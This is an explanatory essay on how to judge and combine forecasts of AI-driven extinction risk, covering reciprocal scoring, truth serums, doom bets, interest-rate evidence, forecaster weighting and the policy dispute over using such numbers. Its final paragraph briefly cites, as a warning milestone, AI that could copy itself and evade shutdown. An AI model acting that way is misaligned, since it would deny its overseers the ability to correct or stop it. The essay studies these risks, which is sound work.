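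Forecasters whose answers are consistent with each other tend to be more accurate. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues reported in 2013 that they had improved on a simple average of forecasts by up to 30 percent in two studies. They adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. One likely reason for the link is that people who check their answers for consistency also take more care over each one.

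But a forecaster can pass all of these tests and still be badly wrong. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million a year and 0.01 percent a century is consistent, and so is someone who says 1 percent and 63 percent. A forecaster could also consistently hold either the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100 or the experts' 3 percent, which come to about one chance in 20,000 a year and one in 2,600 when spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022.

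## Rewarding forecasters before the outcome is known

A forecaster can give consistent answers without working hard on them. Organizers usually encourage hard work with a prize for accuracy, but a prize for a question about 2100 comes far too late. At 3 percent interest, $100 due in 74 years is worth about $11 today. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards they can pay much sooner.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

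The XPT paid participants for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. Organizers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster tries to match the median of the other group's forecasts and loses money in proportion to the square of the gap. The organizers can pay everyone within days.

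The hope is that forecasters rewarded for predicting the answers of careful, skilled people will do best by working out the right answer. Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone says zero, nobody gains by doing the research, because a forecaster who then said 500 million would lose the prize.

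Two assumptions rule out this lazy agreement: the forecasters know that at least one of them will do the research regardless, and they expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer. The others can then win only by doing the research too. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have little reason to expect research to lead them to the same answer, since the two sides in the 22-person project studied the question for eight weeks and ended with estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

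Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. If *f* is a forecaster's report, *θ* the truth and *m* the average of everyone's reports, the forecaster's payoff is

−α(*f* − *θ*)² − π(*f* − *m*)² − cost of effort,

where α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The best report is a weighted average:

*f* = [α × (best guess of *θ*) + π × (best guess of *m*)]/(α + π).

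The model assumes that forecasters' information is unbiased and their errors are independent. Each forecaster's best guess of the others' average is then also their best guess of the truth, so they report it honestly, and a larger prize makes them work harder.

Rewarding forecasters for matching the group's average distorts their reports when they expect that average to differ from their own estimate. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20 percent, expects the others to average 2 percent, and cares equally about reporting the truth and winning the prize. The forecaster's best report is 11 percent, and doubling the prize lowers it to 8 percent. The XPT avoided this by asking forecasters separately for their own beliefs and their predictions of others' forecasts.

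Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything they think the others don't know. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share information. A team of 50 will miss an obscure article only 0.5 percent of the time if each member has a 10 percent chance of finding it, but 60 percent of the time if each has a 1 percent chance, so the remedy often fails for the rarest knowledge.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

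In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions they could soon check. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten outcomes for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. For each, they gave a median and four other points to describe their uncertainty.

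The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same amount only by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also competed for accuracy prizes. The results for the typical member of each group were as follows, with errors in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so that lower is better:

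| Group | Error in median forecasts | Error across the full range | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For median forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked as well as ordinary scoring. Across the full range, it improved on the control group only about two thirds as much as ordinary scoring did, a significant difference. This matters for catastrophes, which lie at the far end of a forecaster's range. The test was also an easy one for reciprocal scoring, because participants tried to match superforecasters who were accurate about events less than four weeks away, whereas nobody knows whether any panel is accurate about 2100.

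In the other study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how eleven policies and two combinations of policies would change the total. They worked for two weeks, and their pay depended on how closely they matched the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

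The forecasts of total deaths were inaccurate despite the forecasters' agreement. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. That was near their 75th percentile, so the miss was not shocking. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The payment did not depend on these errors, so two teams that made the same mistake would still earn full marks.

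Most forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterward, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15 percent on average.

Teams can also agree because they read the same things. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that forecasters could match the scientific evidence on COVID-19 policies by finding the best-known paper and repeating its results. Published estimates of AI risk create a similar problem. A reader noticed that the XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 percent. The XPT's own medians are now well known, so participants in a new tournament could earn money by repeating them, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation of those medians.

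In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call such measures "silver-standard". They advise trusting these measures only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict outcomes that people can check.

### Do the best predictors of others know more about the risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The difference was large for AI, where the best-scoring fifth of the domain experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 12 percent for all the experts.

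These participants may have had better judgment in general. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, which could produce the same pattern. In their published account of the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Suppose a group's median estimate of a risk is 1 percent, and each forecaster tries to predict that median by guessing halfway between it and their own estimate. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1 percent guesses 0.55 percent and misses by 0.45 percentage points. One who puts it at 20 percent guesses 10.5 percent and misses by 9.5 points. The second forecaster scores far worse, although neither knows more than the other about the group or the world.

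Two other results from the XPT support this explanation. First, superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other people's forecasts only because they were better at predicting those of superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Second, accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risk. If predicting other people's forecasts were a sign of general forecasting skill, and that skill led people to lower estimates of risk, the most accurate forecasters should have given lower estimates.

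A survey on another speculative subject found no clear link between experts' beliefs and their skill at predicting their peers' answers. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience might exist and what would follow. On two of the questions, participants also predicted the median answer of their own expert group. Caviola and Saad tested whether accuracy on these predictions correlated with about 50 other answers. Four correlations were statistically significant, but chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

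The better predictors tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, the opposite of the caution seen in the XPT. The evidence is weak, because a score based on two questions is noisy. Caviola and Saad also warn that a good score may only mean that a participant had guessed who else was taking the survey. On present evidence, skill at predicting others is a poor reason to trust someone's estimate of AI risk.

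### Rewards for honest minority opinions

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for agreeing with the group. The Bayesian truth serum, which the MIT researcher Dražen Prelec published in 2004, can also reward people for an honest minority opinion. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. Someone who chose answer *k* scores

ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ) + the sum over all answers *j* of *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ).

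Here *x* is the share of people who chose an answer, *y* is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted, and *p* is the share that this person predicted. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum, zero, when they are exactly right.

Suppose a group is asked whether the risk of extinction from AI is above 1 percent. Everyone predicts that 20 percent of the group will say yes, but 30 percent do. Because yes was more common than predicted, each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, for their answer, while each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

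In Prelec's model, people who hold an opinion reasonably take it as a sign that others hold it too. They therefore expect it to be more common than the group predicts, so they expect to score best by stating it. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and its members would all have the same beliefs given the same information. In an experiment that Karger and colleagues cite, the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

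Peer prediction, a related method, needs only two people. The organizer uses Anna's report to calculate how likely Ben is to give each possible report, and scores Anna on how well those probabilities predict Ben's actual report. Anna does best by being honest if Ben is honest and the organizer knows how their information is related. A simpler version pays two people for giving similar answers, but Karger and colleagues cite a proof that this draws out only what both already know.

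These methods can reward honesty without ensuring accuracy. If everyone sincerely believes something false, they all do best by reporting that belief. Prelec's assumption about shared beliefs is also doubtful here, since the two sides in the 22-person project still disagreed after discussing much of the same evidence.

### Betting on the end of the world

A bet costs people money when they are wrong, but in an ordinary bet on extinction, a pessimist who was right could never collect. Caplan and Yudkowsky avoided this problem with a 2017 bet that paid the pessimist first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date.

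The price of this bet reflects both the risk of extinction and ordinary interest. Turning $100 into $200 over the bet's almost thirteen years takes a return of 5.5 percent a year. Caplan described it as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how it differed from any other loan.

The risk that a pessimist must believe in depends on how much they value money now over money later for ordinary reasons, such as impatience. If that preference is worth *r* a year, the bet is attractive only when their probability of doom is above

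1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

With no such preference, the threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 35 percent if *r* is 2 percent and to 17 percent if *r* is 4 percent. At 5.5 percent it is about zero, so even someone who saw no danger might accept. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at a real rate below 5.5 percent should take the loan instead of the bet, however likely they think catastrophe is. The loan costs less if the world survives and, like the bet, would not have to be repaid if the world ended.

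In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. The money now doubles in less than four years, a return of at least 19 percent a year. Ordinary impatience explains less of this return. If *r* is 4 percent, Colbourn gains only if he puts the risk above about 42 percent. Still, many people borrow at similar rates on credit cards without expecting a catastrophe.

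A bet is some evidence that a person means what they say. Colbourn made an earlier bet in 2024, in which the other side gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. He has to repay €20,000, plus inflation, if he or his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. He said he mainly wanted to show that he took the danger seriously, and that he thought the money would do more good now than later. These motives make it harder to infer from the bet's terms how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, since he might accept a financial loss for the publicity.

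Yudkowsky's bet is weaker evidence even of sincerity. The sum was small, and he said the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He was half-jokingly trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record by getting him to bet on humanity's survival.

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay. A pessimist who sets aside $200 to guarantee repayment has less to spend than before the bet. One who sets nothing aside may be unable to pay, and the people surest of doom have the least reason to save. An optimist should therefore ask a sincere pessimist for better terms. This raises the price of the bet even if the optimist's estimate of the risk of catastrophe stays the same.

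Betting sincerely doesn't show whose estimate is accurate, since people can sincerely believe something false. If Caplan collects in 2030, the world's survival will have been only about 1.5 times (1/0.65) as likely under a forecast of no risk as under a forecast of a 35 percent chance of doom. Bets are more informative when they concern events that leave both sides able to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), for example, describes a bet at odds of 4 to 1 against US output per person growing 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033.

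*Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses a chain of prediction markets that would let traders collect their winnings sooner. Traders today would bet on the market price in five years, traders then would bet on the price five years later, and so on until 2095, when traders would bet on the real outcome in 2100. This might work for questions such as whether America's economy will be larger than China's. It fails for extinction, because shares that pay out only after extinction are worthless to everyone. Their price in 2095 would be close to zero however great the danger, and traders in every earlier market would predict that.

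### What interest rates can show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for evidence in the much larger market for long-term loans. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them far richer or to kill them, so lenders who expect either should demand higher interest. But real interest rates (rates after inflation) on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

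A standard formula in economics shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × (expected growth) + (yearly risk of extinction),

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives a rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. A 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years would add about 7 percentage points.

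Most forecasters' disagreements about extinction risk would hardly affect interest rates. A 20 percent risk of extinction, spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, adds 0.3 percentage points to the rate. The XPT experts' 3 percent adds 0.04 points, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent adds 0.005. Bond yields often move by more than 0.04 points in a day. Low rates are therefore evidence against near-certain extinction or explosive growth within a few years, but they can't help an observer choose between the superforecasters and the experts.

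Even the evidence against the extreme views depends on how people behave. Someone who expects doom may still plan for the case in which they survive, since their savings will matter only then. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI brought new things worth buying, such as treatments for aging, people might save more to afford them, which would push rates down.

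Economists now disagree even about whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Maresca (2025) built a model in which households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, and found that expecting it could raise rates well in advance. In his later model, described in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. Yields on bonds of every maturity fall slightly.

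The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5 percent in early 2023 to about 2.5 percent in 2025. If Chow and colleagues are right, this may be because investors came to expect larger effects from AI, whether good or bad. But government borrowing and central-bank policy also affect yields, and in Maresca's later model the same expectations would have lowered them.

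## Turning the evidence into weights

Interest rates can't separate the superforecasters from the experts, so an evaluator who wants to weigh the two groups has to go back to the questions that have resolved. If those questions tested exactly the skill needed for 2100, Bayes' theorem would be enough: multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened. Since skill may carry over only partly, the rule needs one more number, *t*:

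new weight ∝ old weight × (probability given to the observed outcomes)^*t*

The rule multiplies the odds between two forecasters by the Bayes factor raised to the power *t*. At *t* = 1, near-term accuracy carries over fully to the long-run question, and the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. The weights don't change at *t* = 0, because near-term accuracy then has no bearing on the long-run question. A Bayes factor of 16 would count as 4 if *t* were 0.5, and as 2 if *t* were 0.25.

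### The rule applied to the XPT

The XPT's four AI results favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if an evaluator treats them as independent, and by about 3 to 1 if they count as one event. Suppose the evaluator starts with equal weights on the experts' 3 percent and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which gives a blended risk of 1.7 percent. The results for several values of *t* are:

| *t* | Weight on experts (3 to 1) | Blended risk | Weight on experts (65 to 1) | Blended risk |
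|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.7% | 50% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.8% | 60% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 1.9% | 74% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 2.0% | 89% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 75% | 2.3% | 98% | 3.0% |

Treating the four results as one event gives a ratio of 3 to 1, almost the same as using a *t* of 0.25, since the fourth root of 65 is 2.8. A low power can therefore correct for either overlap among the questions or weak transfer to 2100. An evaluator who worries about both has to correct for each, for example by starting from 3 to 1 and then applying a *t* of 0.25, which moves the blend only from 1.7 to 1.9 percent.

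The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the blend stays at 1.7 percent whatever *t* is. There is a good case for using only the AI questions, which are closest to the subject, but someone who chooses questions after seeing the results can select the ones that produce the blend they want.

Giving more weight to the more accurate participants wouldn't help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so the reweighting would barely change the average, even if skill carried over perfectly to long-term questions.

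The method is also limited because a weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest inputs, so no milestone result can push this blend above 3 percent or below 0.38 percent. The AI results surprised both groups, which might be a reason for both to change their estimates, but the rule can only shift weight from one group to the other.

The choice of whom to include can therefore matter more than the scores. Giving 5 percent of the weight to someone who puts the risk at 20 percent would raise the blend from 2.3 percent to 3.2 percent. That is a bigger change than going from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1 makes in the 3-to-1 column.

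### Where *t* could come from

Statisticians have used the same device for years and call it a tempered or "power" likelihood. Holmes and Walker (2017), in *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, explain that Bayesian updating proceeds at the right speed only if the statistical model is true. If the model is wrong, ordinary updating can lead to overconfidence, and raising the likelihood to a power below 1 slows the updating down.

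In one of their examples, they generated counts with a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 14.44, then fitted a model that assumes the two are equal. Their formula gives a power of about 0.68 for those figures. The four AI results present a similar problem, because they moved together more than a model that treats the questions as independent allows.

Medical statisticians face a problem closer to the transfer problem when they use an old clinical trial to help analyze a new one with somewhat different patients. They raise the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0, which ignores the old trial, and 1, which counts it fully. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews this "power prior" and its relatives. With a power of 0.3, an old trial of 100 patients counts roughly as much as 30 new patients. Each old trial can have its own power. An evaluator of forecasters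 could likewise fix one power for AI questions and a lower one for climate questions before looking at the scores.

The best power depends on how different the old and new situations are. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived it as

*a* = *d*/(2*ND* + *d*),

where *N* is the number of old observations, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and *D* measures how far the old data differ from the new, per observation. Suppose a treatment worked for 50 percent of the old patients and would work for 57 percent of the new ones. Then *D* is about 0.01, and with *d* = 1 the best power is 0.57 for 38 old patients but only 0.05 for 1,000. The old data never count for more than 50 new patients, however many there are.

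If forecasting works similarly, resolving hundreds more near-term questions won't overcome weak transfer. The comparison is loose, since Reznik's formula concerns estimates of a quantity, whereas the evaluator is choosing between forecasters. The evaluator also can't measure *D*, because that would require outcomes from the period being forecast. Reznik does find that a rough guess is good enough, because using double the best power reduces accuracy only slightly.

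Other statisticians are less reassuring about how to choose the power. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) recommends setting it by an outside standard, such as accuracy on new data, because ordinary Bayesian updating is not a suitable way to learn it. McLatchie and Fong (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, warn that even finding the power that predicts best is an ill-defined problem. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that, in a standard model, one of the many rival methods can fix the power before any data arrive.

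The natural outside standard for forecasters is whether those who did well at short range also did well at long range. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, the specialists led at every range on nuclear proliferation but at none on borders, so *t* probably differs between subjects. When the XPT questions for 2030 resolve, we can directly compare accuracy over about three years with accuracy over about eight, though we will still have to guess about the remaining seventy. Until 2030, the most honest course is to show the blend for several values of *t*.

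The rule also gives too much weight to very strong evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that skill carries over fully and a 50 percent chance that it doesn't carry over at all. Starting from equal weights, their trust in the better forecaster should never exceed 75 percent, which is halfway between certainty and an even split. But with a *t* of 0.5, the rule reduces a Bayes factor of a million only to 1,000, which still raises trust to 99.9 percent. When the Bayes factor is only 3, the two approaches give nearly the same result, 62.5 and 63 percent.

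### Two ways to average

The blends so far are plain weighted means. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which often gives a much lower answer. A risk of 20 percent is odds of 0.25, and 0.12 percent is odds of about 0.0012. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.7 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for the plain mean.

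| Estimates and weights | Plain mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3%, equal weights | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.38% and 3%, 3 to 1 for the higher | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.12% and 20%, equal weights | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.12% and 20%, 3 to 1 for the higher | 15.0% | 6.2% |

When the forecasts of the two sides in the 22-person project are averaged, tripling the odds in favor of the worried group changes the combined forecast less than switching the averaging method does.

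Each method suits a different kind of disagreement. Imagine two urns, one with 20 percent red balls and the other with 0.12 percent. If a coin toss decides which urn you draw from, your chance of getting red is 10.1 percent, and any other answer would lose money in a bet. The plain mean is therefore right if one forecaster has the correct picture of the world and the evaluator doesn't know which.

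The geometric mean of two forecasters' odds makes more sense if both looked at the same evidence and made separate errors in reading it. Such errors are often multiplicative, meaning a forecaster is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, and the geometric mean lets them cancel.

Both methods handle extreme estimates of rare events poorly, because the plain mean gives great influence to the most worried forecaster and the geometric mean to the most dismissive. If the skeptics lowered their figure from 0.12 percent to one in a billion, the plain mean would fall only from 10.1 to 10.0 percent, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7 percent to about 0.0016 percent. A single forecaster who said zero would bring the geometric mean to zero.

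The plain mean seems the better choice here. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides held different general views of the world, which resembles two urns more than two noisy readings of one instrument. The weighting rule also assumes that one forecaster's probabilities are right. Both sides could be wrong, so an evaluator should report both averages when they differ this much.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

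A very low estimate faces a problem that no averaging method fixes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the chance of catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in 1,000, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

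Mistakes of this kind are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Their main case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, New York, below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, more than a million times the risk it calculated.

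The Brookhaven argument did contain a flaw: it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, without allowing for the fact that nobody would have been here to observe its destruction. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody could have known that beforehand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same argument about court cases, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

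For AI, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a forecaster's reasoning is badly wrong, and that the risk is 5 percent if it is. Both figures are invented, but they show where the correction matters:

| Original estimate | After allowing for error |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.5% |
| 0.12% | 0.6% |
| 0.38% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 18.5% |
| 99% | 89.6% |

Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also applies to very high estimates. Someone who is 99 percent sure of doom gives survival a 1 percent chance, and the correction raises that to about 10 percent. Estimates in the middle barely change, because a forecaster at 20 percent already gives both outcomes a substantial chance.

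This doesn't settle the dispute in favor of the middle, because the correction depends on the risk if the reasoning fails, and that number is another guess. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5 percent, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007 percent. Most things a person knows little about don't happen, so ignorance alone doesn't justify a high estimate.

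The correction can also count the same doubt twice. Ord and colleagues wrote about calculations, which can't include the chance that they are mistaken. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is a judgment, and many of them may have thought the risk was far smaller but raised their estimate in case they were wrong. Before adjusting the figure, an evaluator should ask them whether they did this.

A low estimate deserves more trust if it rests on several independent arguments. Suppose a skeptic has two independent reasons to think catastrophe is unlikely, either of which would be enough, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that both fail is only 1 percent. Allowing for that chance raises an estimate of 0.12 percent to just 0.17 percent, compared with 0.6 percent if the skeptic had only one of the reasons.

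Long chains of steps need the opposite treatment. In 2015 Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 percent by giving him a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. As titotal notes, Silver probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Some arguments for near-certain doom similarly list many conditions that must all be met for humanity to survive. Six independent conditions at 50 percent each would leave a 1.6 percent chance of survival, but a world that meets one is probably more likely to meet the others.

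### Deferring to others or judging for oneself

Readers who have studied the arguments and formed their own estimate can treat themselves as one more forecaster. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and gives that estimate a fifth of the weight would move the blend from 2.3 percent to 2.9 percent. The right weight depends on how well people with similar knowledge and track records usually forecast, so for most people it is low.

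Averaging forecasts can count the same opinion more than once. titotal describes how a prominent thinker might suggest a figure of 5 percent, which a few colleagues then adopt with small changes, until everyone else takes 5 percent as the moderate consensus. If the first person had said 0.1 percent, that might have become the consensus. Ten estimates that all derive from one person's estimate contain little more information than the original, so giving each full weight makes the average look much more reliable than it is.

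One remedy is for forecasters to keep two estimates, one based only on their own reading of the arguments and another that also takes account of what others think. The second is better for making decisions, but the first is more useful to other people, who can average it with their own without counting anyone's opinion twice.

The weight given to a group of forecasters can also vary by question. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* advises anyone who insists on using these estimates to prefer the superforecasters', arguing that specialists generally forecast worse than trained generalists. Later evidence doesn't support that as a general rule, since the specialists did better on nuclear proliferation and on the XPT's AI questions, and worse on climate technology. A reader could reasonably give AI experts more weight on how fast AI will improve, but no extra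 weight on how governments would respond to a dangerous system.

### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the same essay that governments shouldn't use estimates of extinction risk at all. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons for AI, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

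A forecaster could also derive the probability from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids. People who have tried this for AI have assumed, for example, that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions shaky, and even a correct one would not settle whether people could control the AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

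Their political argument is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly has to explain why to the people who lose out, and a forecast of a 3 percent risk doesn't count as an explanation. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

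Officials may not understand the numbers either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high to count as optimism.

Defenders of the forecasts reply that officials can't avoid judging the risk. Calling it negligible is also an estimate, but people understand that word differently and nobody can score it afterward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem to the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA approved in 1986 despite engineers' warnings. The engineers had no large statistical trials to cite, but launching was a choice too. The essay argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision makers have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have no others.

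A standard objection to this reasoning is that it would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That is true of many of them, but the dispute is about whether to believe them.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a stronger reply. If nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so that doubts about the numbers count against restriction. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

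Another commenter raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected engineers to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be near zero, but canceling the deflection for that reason would be a disaster. Forecasters who give a low estimate for AI may likewise be assuming that people will take the precautions under debate.

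### Policies that suit more than one forecaster

Many decisions don't require a choice between the superforecasters and the experts. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction by one hundredth of its present size, and a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The policy is worth its cost if

risk > cost/(0.01 × $8,000 trillion).

If the policy costs $10 billion, the risk has to be above 0.0125 percent, or one in 8,000, to justify it. The superforecasters, the experts and both sides of the 22-person project would all approve it. If it costs $1 trillion, the threshold is 1.25 percent, and the answer depends on which forecasters the government trusts and even on how it averages their estimates. With equal weights on 0.38 and 3 percent, the plain mean is 1.7 percent, which is above the threshold, but the geometric mean is 1.1 percent, which is below it.

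The weak point in this calculation is the assumed effect of one hundredth. Narayanan and Kapoor think some policies, such as restricting AI development, would make things worse. If so, a higher estimate of the risk is a stronger reason to reject them. Uncertainty about an actual policy's effect may well matter more than the difference between 0.38 and 3 percent.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that make sense under a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who objected to their confidence added that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a plausible example, since it would hinder someone planning an attack whether or not they had help from AI.

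Their later work builds on this idea. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues against treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published that November, calls advanced AI transformative and predicts that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argues that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. It calls for a broad set of defenses, of which alignment is only one, and describes society's resilience as the most neglected.

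Kapoor and colleagues also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, the step on which many forecasts of explosive progress depend. They ask AI agents to do open-ended research instead of tasks with easily checked answers. In the first trials, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Measuring this progress is consistent with the 2024 essay, which rejected forecasts of extinction but supported forecasts of milestones. It also gives people with very different estimates of the risk results they can all track.

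A government that adopts only policies every forecaster accepts is in effect using the least worried forecaster's estimate for all its expensive decisions. It can partly avoid this by deciding in advance which milestones would trigger costlier measures. For example, the skeptics in the 22-person project expected to raise their estimate tenfold if testers found AI that could copy itself and evade shutdown. By their estimate, a government could then justify spending up to ten times as much on the same proportional reduction in risk.
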